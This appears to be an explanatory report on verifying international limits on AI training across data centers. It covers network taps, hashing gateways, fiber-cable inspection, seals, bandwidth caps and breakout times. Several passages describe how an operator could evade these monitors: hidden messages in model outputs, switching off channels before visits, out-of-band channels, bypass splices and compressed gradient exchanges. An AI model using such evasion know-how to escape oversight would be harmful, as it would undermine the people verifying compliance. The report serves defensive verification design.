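A splitter weakens the live signal by diverting some of its light to the monitor. For a 70/30 splitter, the cabling maker Siemon lists losses of up to 2.1 decibels on the live path and 5.8 on the copy, which leaves at least 62% of the light for the link and 26% for the monitor. Crook and Carpenter explain in *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules* that engineers have to fit this loss into the link's power budget. That budget can be very tight inside a data center, where short links have no amplifiers. A long link between sites has amplifiers at its ends, so the loss from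 a small splitter placed after one of them should be easier to accommodate.

The verifier does not have to see the copied data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway at the edge of the data center that calculates hashes of everything that passes through it. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backward. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers, which repeats the declared computation and checks the result.

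The gateway also removes ways for an operator to hide messages. It overwrites free fields in packet headers with random numbers that both parties help generate, so neither can choose them. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which prevents the operator from signaling through small delays. A splitter on the verifier's line gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and check that no secrets are leaking.

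Encryption between sites is not a serious obstacle to this design. Cankaya and colleagues place the gateway on the data center's side of the point where the data center removes that encryption. If the data are still encrypted there, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the operator stores the keys for later checks. The operator can't do this with hardware that hides the keys even from its owner, which Nvidia is starting to build into its systems.

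### What taps would cost

The most detailed cost estimates come from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026. For tapping traffic between a data center and the outside world, the study assumes 200,000 chips answering users' questions, which produce about 600 Gb/s of text and packaging. It sizes the taps for 100 times that rate, 60 Tb/s, which requires 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. The total is $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a data center of that size.

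That would easily cover a 3.2 Tb/s training link, but not Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario, where each site has two 6 Pb/s links. If the cost grew in proportion, the equipment to hash only the outgoing data would cost $177 million per site, or about 1.7% of the cost of the average site's buildings and racks.

Storage costs also grow with the link's data rate. A steady 3.2 Tb/s adds up to 12,600 petabytes a year in one direction. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an upper estimate of a tenth of that for a cluster of 100,000 chips serving users, with hard drives costing €22.5 million. At the same price, keeping every gradient for a year would cost about €225 million, so a verifier would probably have to accept samples or a shorter storage period.

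Cankaya expects to use sampling for traffic between chips inside a data center and estimates the cost at 0.2% to 1.5% of the whole facility's cost, depending on where the taps go. At the low end, splitters cover all the fibers leaving a group of 256 chips, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a processor. The processor handles about 20 Gb/s, or 0.01% of the traffic. The equipment costs about $25,000 for a group worth $12 million. The high end includes replacing transceivers that don't leave enough light for a splitter. Taps on the storage network would add 0.3% to 0.5%. These figures exclude guards, cameras and other protection against someone routing a cable around the tap.

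Random sampling can work even at a low rate. If 1% of the traffic on a link came from an undeclared training run, 500 independent samples would have a 99.3% chance of including some of it. The verifier would still have to recognize that traffic as undeclared, which requires a good record of what the operator claims to be running.

### What is still missing

Nobody has yet built the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a Python simulation that ran at about 39 Mb/s, some 20,000 times slower than one 800 Gb/s channel. That speed is weak evidence of how fast dedicated chips could run, and the individual parts are much further along. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to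 copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a switch to remove hidden signals from packet headers and timing.

The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether passive splitters work at the symbol rates of current AI networks. Cankaya expects the copied light to need amplification at the highest of those rates. Even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably increase link failures across a large network, and one failed link can interrupt a training run.

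Hidden messages are the hardest problem. A model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could choose among the variations to encode secret data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates a worst case of 40 Mb/s for a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a serious risk for an agreement about the use of models, but less serious for a limit on multi-site training, because 40 Mb/s is 1/160 of the 6.4 Gb/s in the earlier example. Stronger compression would narrow that gap.

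The design does not limit hidden messages in data entering a site. A verifier would therefore need gateways at both sites to prevent them from exchanging results, because each site's updates have to leave through its own gateway.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat taps as one of six layers of verification, alongside features built into chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that an operator will be able to evade the technical layers until research has progressed substantially. The simplest way to evade a tap on a cable is to send the data over another strand, so a verifier who monitors the 16 lit strands in the example still has to check the 848 dark ones.

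### Inspecting the 864-strand cable

Suppose this cable now also has one pair filled only with noise and one with all 64 channels live and 90% full. On each of the eight original pairs, 20 channels are live and 40% full, and filler occupies the other 44 slots. The table gives the readings for one pair of each kind, in one direction.

| Instrument | Dark pair | Noise only | 20 live channels | 64 live channels, busy |
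|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter or clip-on detector | No light | Light | Light | Light |
| Reflectometer | Length and loss to the first amplifier | The same, at a wavelength outside the channels | The same | The same |
| Spectrum analyzer | Nothing | 64 slots filled | 64 slots filled | 64 slots filled |
| Coherent receiver | No signal | Noise in every slot | 20 channels of 800 Gb/s | 64 channels of 800 Gb/s |
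| Port counters | No active ports | No active ports | 16 Tb/s lit, 6.4 Tb/s sent | 51.2 Tb/s lit, 46 Tb/s sent |

Checking all 864 strands for light would take about 14 hours at one minute each. Testing 64 slots on both strands of the ten lit pairs would require 1,280 measurements with a coherent receiver, or about 11 hours at 30 seconds each. Two inspectors could do this in a few days if they had access to both buildings and the operator could tolerate the interruptions.

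The coherent receiver and the port counters are most useful together. If the operator hid 60 of the 160 ports on the eight original pairs, the receiver would still detect 160 live channels, and the operator would have to explain the difference.

The noise-filled pair is the most likely to cause a false alarm, since it can look busy on three of the instruments. Test pulses from a technician's reflectometer could also make a dark strand appear lit. Several companies may share the cable, so real traffic may be unrelated to the AI sites. Cankaya stresses that a mismatch does not show whether cheating or a fault caused it, and proposes that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

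Misses are more worrying. On a short link without amplifiers, an operator could put channels in the O band, where an analyzer set to the C and L bands would not record them. A power meter would detect their light because it measures a much wider range of wavelengths. Nothing at the patch panel would reveal a strand that leaves the cable at a splice point before reaching the building. To find such a strand, the inspector has to compare reflectometer lengths with the route map or open the splice box.

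### One visit, random visits and permanent monitors

All these readings apply only to the moment of the inspection. An operator with transponders in place can switch channels off before an announced visit and back on afterward. According to Bell Labs, well-designed equipment usually takes 5 to 15 seconds to restore channels after an outage. A single visit can still usefully record things that change slowly, such as the number of strands, the equipment in the racks and where each strand leads.

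Random visits are harder for an operator to prepare for. If inspectors came at unpredictable times, on average every 30 days, there would be a 96% chance of at least one visit during a 100-day training run. But an inspector needs several minutes to get from the gate to the cable, while the operator needs only seconds to turn off the lasers. Pausing the data exchange for an eight-hour visit once a month would take up about 1% of the run's time. Inspectors should therefore look for unexplained transponders and patch cords as well as light, since this equipment takes longer to remove.

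Some training methods use the link so rarely that even a surprise measurement could miss the traffic. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B exchanged results for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of calculation. If an operator lit a strand only for such exchanges, one instantaneous reading would have about a 6% chance of detecting light.

Port counters partly solve this problem because they keep counting traffic between inspections. A link that averaged 3.2 Tb/s for 30 days would add about one exabyte to the totals, even if it was dark whenever an inspector was present. An operator could restart the switch to clear the count, but would then have to explain the restart. Inspectors would have to trust the switch's software or have their own counter on the link.

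A permanent monitor covers the time between visits. On a dark strand, it can be as simple as a light sensor at each end that records the power every second and raises an alarm when light appears. At two bytes per reading, 848 strands produce about 150 megabytes a day per building. A lit strand needs a coherent receiver that scans the slots in turn, or a tap if the verifier also wants to know what the data are. Someone also has to protect the monitors, for example with seals, and check that no strand bypasses them.

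How often a verifier has to check depends on how fast the operator could add capacity. A dark pair with no amplifiers in the huts would probably take weeks or months to light, so monthly visits to the huts could give some warning. If the operator added a channel to a pair whose line system was already running, only a permanent monitor could detect the change on the same day.

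## What an agreement could count, seal or cap

Inspectors with access to both buildings and the huts between them could work out all four figures for the 864-strand cable in the original worked example: 22.1 Pb/s of potential capacity, 410 Tb/s equipped, 128 Tb/s lit and 51 Tb/s of traffic. An agreement would have to say which figure it limits and set the limit. The table shows four possible limits, each equal to the data rate that one of the training runs discussed earlier would need. A link held below that rate would be too slow for that run.

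| Limit | Run that needs this rate | Potential | Equipped | Lit | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pb/s | 72 trillion parameters, exchange in 0.2 seconds | Over | Under | Under | Under |
| 230 Tb/s | 72 trillion parameters, exchange over a 5-second step | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| 3.2 Tb/s | 1 trillion parameters, exchange over a 5-second step | Over | Over | Over | Over |
| 6.4 Gb/s | 1 trillion parameters, one exchange every 500 steps | Over | Over | Over | Over |

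At 230 Tb/s, whether the cable complies depends on which limit the treaty sets. The two lowest limits are too low for the cable's ordinary traffic, which is already 16 times 3.2 Tb/s. A limit low enough to stop the trillion-parameter run would therefore also cut off most of the customers.

### Counting potential capacity

Potential capacity is the most stable figure to check, because fiber strands stay in the ground for decades. The parties would agree on a rate for each fiber pair, say 51.2 Tb/s, and inspectors would count the pairs between two AI sites and any empty conduit beside them.

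The United States and the Soviet Union counted nuclear warheads in much this way under START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite START I as a precedent for their own draft treaty and give its limits as 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. START I counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. The number for the American Minuteman III was initially three, so a Minuteman carrying one warhead still counted as three. The rules could also undercount the warheads on bombers. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although the treaty let them carry up to 20.

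An attributed rate for fiber would also be too high in some cases and too low in others. It would count the 424 dark pairs in the example as if they were full, and it would be far too low for a short link without amplifiers, since the London experiment sent 450 Tb/s through a single strand.

The rule would also restrict almost everyone who builds long-distance cable. The Fiber Broadband Association reports an average of 400 strands per occupied conduit. That is 200 pairs, or 10.2 Pb/s, which is more than the highest limit in the table. Negotiators could narrow the rule by counting only the strands that an AI company owns or leases between its sites. A company with eight strands in a shared cable would then be counted at 205 Tb/s and could stay under the 230 Tb/s limit. But inspectors would have to trace each strand and read the contracts, and they would miss any bandwidth the company buys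 as a service on a carrier's own strands.

### Counting equipped capacity

If an agreement counts only fiber pairs with line systems, the dark pairs are excluded and the cable's counted capacity falls to 410 Tb/s. On a 700-mile route, inspectors would have to visit about 13 huts and match the amplifiers there with the equipment at the two ends. Eight pairs would have 104 sets of amplifiers along the route. A hidden ninth pair would need equipment in every hut, so inspectors would have 13 chances to find it.

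This rule penalizes operators who install more capacity than they use. The research network ESnet carries 1.2 to 1.6 Tb/s on each of its core links. If the amplifiers on such a link cover both the C and L bands, the rule would count its fiber pair as 51.2 Tb/s. Five such pairs side by side would exceed a 230 Tb/s limit, even though their lit capacity would be at most 8 Tb/s.

The rule would miss a great deal of capacity on short routes. Cisco's 800 Gb/s modules reach 75 to 80 km without an amplifier, so an operator with two sites 70 km apart could put one module at each end of all 424 dark pairs and gain 339 Tb/s. None of that would count, because equipped capacity depends on line systems and these pairs would have none. A treaty would need to count a transponder as equipment even on a strand with no line system.

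The parties could count every equipped fiber pair at its physical ceiling, about 96.5 Tb/s on a long route, to avoid renegotiating whenever transponders improve. But then only two pairs would fit under a limit of 230 Tb/s.

### Declaring what is lit and sealing the rest

Under the third rule, the operator declares its 160 channels on 8 pairs, and inspectors seal the other strands and the empty conduits. A seal shows that someone has opened the cabinet or splice box, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a strand, and it is useful only if somebody checks it.

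The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has long experience with seals and monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors. The agency's traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph the scratches inside each cap before they issue it and compare them when an inspector brings it back. A newer type sends light through a loop of optical fiber and records the time if anyone opens the loop. The newer type would be more useful for a cable, because an operator could open a cabinet, light a strand for a training run and finish before the next visit.

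The number of seals depends on how much the parties trust the route between the buildings. A 700-mile cable with a splice every 9,000 feet has about 410 splice boxes. One seal on each box, hut and terminal building makes about 425, and 54 such routes would need as many seals as the IAEA has in use. Empty conduits usually pass through the same handholes as the splices, so one seal on a handhole's lid could cover both, though a route may have more handholes than splices.

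Inspectors would also have to seal the 704 empty transponder positions at the two ends. Otherwise the operator could raise lit capacity from 128 to 410 Tb/s without lighting a dark strand.

Carriers and their other customers would bear most of the inconvenience, because a crew repairing a cut cable at night can't wait for an inspector. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses a similar problem with AI chips by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves them, except in emergencies, which the owner must report as soon as practicable. The same terms would probably work for fiber strands.

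The seals would not detect a change in how the operator uses capacity it has already declared. The 128 Tb/s in the example is 40 times what the trillion-parameter run needs at every step, so the owner could send gradients instead of overnight backups without breaking any seal.

New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, had the same weakness. It counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of the attributed numbers used before, and inspectors could choose a missile at a base and have its warheads counted. Each heavy bomber still counted as one warhead. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. The United States cut its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each, but they could still hold three, so the spare places on the missiles and the warheads in storage were like dark strands and boxed transponders. Cable capacity can be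 added much faster, however. A technician can fill an empty channel in a day, while reloading a missile force is slow and happens at bases that the other side watches.

Actual counts also require continuing access, because satellites can't detect which channels are lit. The pandemic stopped New START's inspections in 2020 and they never resumed, but each side could still count the other's silos from space.

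### Capping traffic at the edge of a site

The fourth rule leaves the cable alone and puts a meter or rate limiter on every connection where it exits the site. Inspectors would still have to search for a strand that bypasses the meter, but they would search around one campus instead of along 700 miles.

In the example, a cap of 3 Tb/s would force the owner to drop 94% of the traffic. The parties could exempt backups or customers' data, but then somebody would have to identify the data, which requires network taps instead of simple meters. Capping only the traffic addressed to another AI site would not affect customers, but an operator could evade that cap by forwarding gradients through a rented server in a third city.

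*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates bandwidth caps on AI sites and monitoring of internet traffic as likely ineffective because a determined and skilled developer could evade them too easily. It recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programs, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary intelligence work instead. That judgment is reasonable for training methods that exchange results rarely, but too harsh for the largest conventional runs. A reliable cap of 200 Tb/s would still prevent a 72-trillion-parameter model from exchanging all its gradients in every 5-second step.

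### What counts as one cluster

A rule about links between sites matters only if the law treats linked sites as more than separate facilities. The best-known legal definition of a large computing cluster did not, because it covered only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". That definition came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on such clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the order's thresholds as 10²⁰ operations per second and networking of 100 Gb/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

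The computing threshold equals about 101,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A company with 102,000 of them in one building would have had to report a cluster, but a company with 90,000 in each of two buildings would not, even if a petabit link joined them. This is because the 100 Gb/s threshold applied to the network inside a data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) draws a similar line, counting a system only if it is on "a contiguous campus". That definition is sensible for a survey of construction, but it would create a loophole in a treaty.

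Scher and colleagues closed that loophole in their draft. Their "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 Gb/s, or if someone has networked them to work together. Every covered cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility, and each government must submit a register of its clusters and their interconnects.

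The 25 Gb/s threshold is 1/32 of the capacity of one modern channel. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so private individuals would not break the rule by accident. Small institutions might still do so. Two universities with ten H100s each and a fast research network between them would together exceed the threshold of 16 chips, and might have to move their chips to a monitored facility even if they never train anything jointly.

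The draft also doesn't say whether "bandwidth" means lit capacity, which would give the universities a covered cluster as soon as they connect, or traffic, which would give them one only when they use the connection heavily. If it means traffic, a run that averaged 6.4 Gb/s would stay below the threshold, and only the third test, that the chips work together, would cover it. That test describes the real concern best, but it is the hardest to verify because inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing.

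Anyone drafting a law on data centers, such as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), faces the same choice. If the law defines a data center only as a building, owners remain free to connect the buildings they already have. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts a data center as unauthorized if it exceeds either a computing limit or a separate networking limit.

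### Limits between groups of chips

Most research on capping bandwidth concerns the network inside a data center. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with any others. Ansari also describes a limit of 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) outside an authorized group, an idea that came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment. That limit equals 8 Gb/s, which is more than the 6.4 Gb/s average in the table. Ansari rates limits imposed by outside equipment as feasible in the near term, and limits built into the chips as speculative because nobody makes such chips.

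*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, works out how low a limit could go. It uses the example of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on pods of 128 H100 chips. During training, each pod has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that only answers users' questions needs no gradients, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that it takes in text at 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

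They then assume that a cheater sends 100 times less data per exchange and exchanges data 100 times less often during training, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). To slow this run about a hundredfold, they suggest limiting each pod to 1 megabit per second (0.125 MB/s), but stress that the number is only an illustration.

At that speed, loading the model into a pod's memory would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange gradients during those openings, but the exchanges would be about 28,000 training steps apart, whereas DiLoCo has worked with gaps of 500. Scher and Thiergart add that images and video might not fit under the limit, that someone could hide a radio transmitter in a pod, and that better training methods could require a lower limit. They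 also warn that training might come to depend mostly on data generated by other models, which the limit would not prevent.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on four Nvidia A100 chips, two in each of two machines joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. When they trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer in the ordinary way, traffic between the machines averaged 1 to 3 GB/s. When the machines answered text questions, it was around 10 KB/s, some 100,000 times less. Generating images took up to 700 KB/s. The paper proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, eight times what Scher and Thiergart had suggested.

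Next they tried to evade their own monitor by training the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging results once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the limit.

This is good evidence that plain DiLoCo is easy to recognize between two nodes, but weaker evidence that a cheater who tries harder would be caught. The volunteers behind Covenant-72B compressed each exchange 146-fold. With the same compression, the 8-billion-parameter model would send about 220 megabytes each time. Spread over 20 minutes, that is 0.18 MB/s, below both the limit and the second alarm, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin set at 2 gigabytes per hour. A trillion-parameter model would be much harder to hide, since one compressed exchange would take more than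 seven hours at 1 MB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several limits of their test. Their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, so an average developer could falsify its reports. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds and covers only the main connections. Real clusters are far larger than the test setup and serve models in more complicated ways. They did not test methods that train only a small part of a model, or reinforcement learning, which looks like permitted use because it consists largely of answering questions.

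Their figure of 700 KB/s for images came from a cluster of four chips handling one request every two seconds, or about 1.4 MB per image. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a pod of 128 would send more than 20 MB/s, above the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for the cheater in their scenario. Better image compression would reduce this traffic, but for pods that generate images, the gap between permitted and prohibited traffic may be narrow or absent.

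### From groups of chips to whole sites

A limit on the data rate out of every pod would also restrict training between distant sites, and nobody would have to measure the cable. A pod that can send only 125 KB/s is held to that rate whether the data is going to the next rack or to another state. This works for chips that the agreement allows only to answer questions. Under a cap on the size of each facility, however, operators are allowed to train within a site and need fast networks there, so the limit would have to apply at the edge of the site.

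The huge gap in traffic between training and ordinary use disappears at the edge of a site. For a site using 200,000 chips to answer questions, Scher and Thiergart's figure of 85 KB/s per pod implies about 1.1 Gb/s of text. Cankaya's estimate for the same number of chips, which includes the packaging around the text, is 600 Gb/s. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 500, so negotiators would have to measure traffic at real sites before choosing a cap.

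A cap of 600 Gb/s would allow about 94 times the bandwidth needed by the trillion-parameter run that exchanges results once every 500 steps. It would also allow the steadier version, which needs 133 Gb/s. A cap of 1.1 Gb/s would force the first run to slow down or compress its updates about sixfold, which looks achievable. That cap would also hinder honest operators, because sending one copy of a trillion-parameter model to the site would take about four hours.

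Backups, video and database copies from ordinary cloud services can look like a steady stream of gradients on a traffic meter. Scher and colleagues propose that governments avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, to make it easier to verify what the chips do. Separation would also make a traffic cap more workable, since it would remove much of the innocent traffic from the AI site's connections. Cloud companies often house the two kinds of computer together today, and Scher and colleagues concede that the inconvenience of changing this might outweigh the benefit.

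### Undeclared links and hidden chips

Several studies of verification assume that inspectors will have to deal with distributed training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that rules and inspections must cover small data centers as well as large ones. They still expect that a few years of serious work could make rules on data center computing verifiable, using special monitoring hardware at each site and a jointly trusted data center to check the results.

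Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Verifiers must account for all the work done in known data centers, and rule out both hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. Under this approach, an undeclared cable between two known sites would matter less, because the chips' records should reveal any computing run split between them. The hardware to produce such records at scale does not exist yet, so the cable remains useful evidence.

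*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Five sets include restrictions on bandwidth or delay, which the paper lists among measures to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules. It also lists eight kinds of measures for finding hidden capacity, including satellites, power monitoring and whistleblower protections. These are meant mostly to find chips, buildings and people, and none is specifically a search for undeclared cables.

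That gap matters because inspectors may miss some large groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most groups of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them. If someone actively conceals them, they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips each could together do the work of one site of 100,000, minus the losses from distributed training, and each would be easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect low-bandwidth training to make any given threshold harder to enforce.

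### Breakout time

The table compares breakout times (how long an operator would take to exceed a limit) for four ways to add capacity to the example cable over 700 miles. The first three times are estimates based on the work involved, for an operator that already has the equipment. The fourth is based on a Zayo executive's remark about years of planning, permitting and materials.

| Way to add capacity | Possible gain | Breakout time | What could delay it |
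|---|---|---|---|
| New transponders in empty channels | 282 Tb/s | A day to a week | No modules in stock |
| Lighting dark strands | Up to 21.7 Pb/s; 12 more pairs would bring the total to 1 Pb/s | Weeks to a few months | Gaps in the strands, or huts without room or power |
| New 1,728-strand cable in a spare conduit | Up to 44.2 Pb/s | About a month for the cable with 20 crews, then as for dark strands | Blocked conduits, scarce cable |
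| New trench | No fixed limit | Years | Permits, rock, land rights |

An agreement could lengthen these times by limiting stocks of spare transponders and amplifiers, since new ones can take more than a year to arrive. Scher and colleagues similarly propose limiting yearly chip production so that no country can build up a surplus and then withdraw. Limiting optical spares would slow only large upgrades, since the trillion-parameter run needs only eight modules.

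Inspectors' warning time is the breakout time minus the time they take to notice. Suppose lighting a dark pair takes six weeks and the operator has to break a seal on the first day. Inspectors who check the seals every four weeks would have at least two weeks' warning before the pair could carry data. If the operator instead fills empty channels in a day, it could use the new capacity for almost four weeks before inspectors on the same schedule found out.

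The register in the draft treaty would be slower still, because governments have to update it only every 90 days. An operator who added channels and started a 100-day training run the day after one update would have finished almost 90% of the run when the next was due. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, also provides for continuous monitoring inside declared facilities and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any of these sites within 12 hours from an international airport. That is fast enough to catch a crew splicing cable, but an operator can switch off a channel in seconds, before inspectors arrive.
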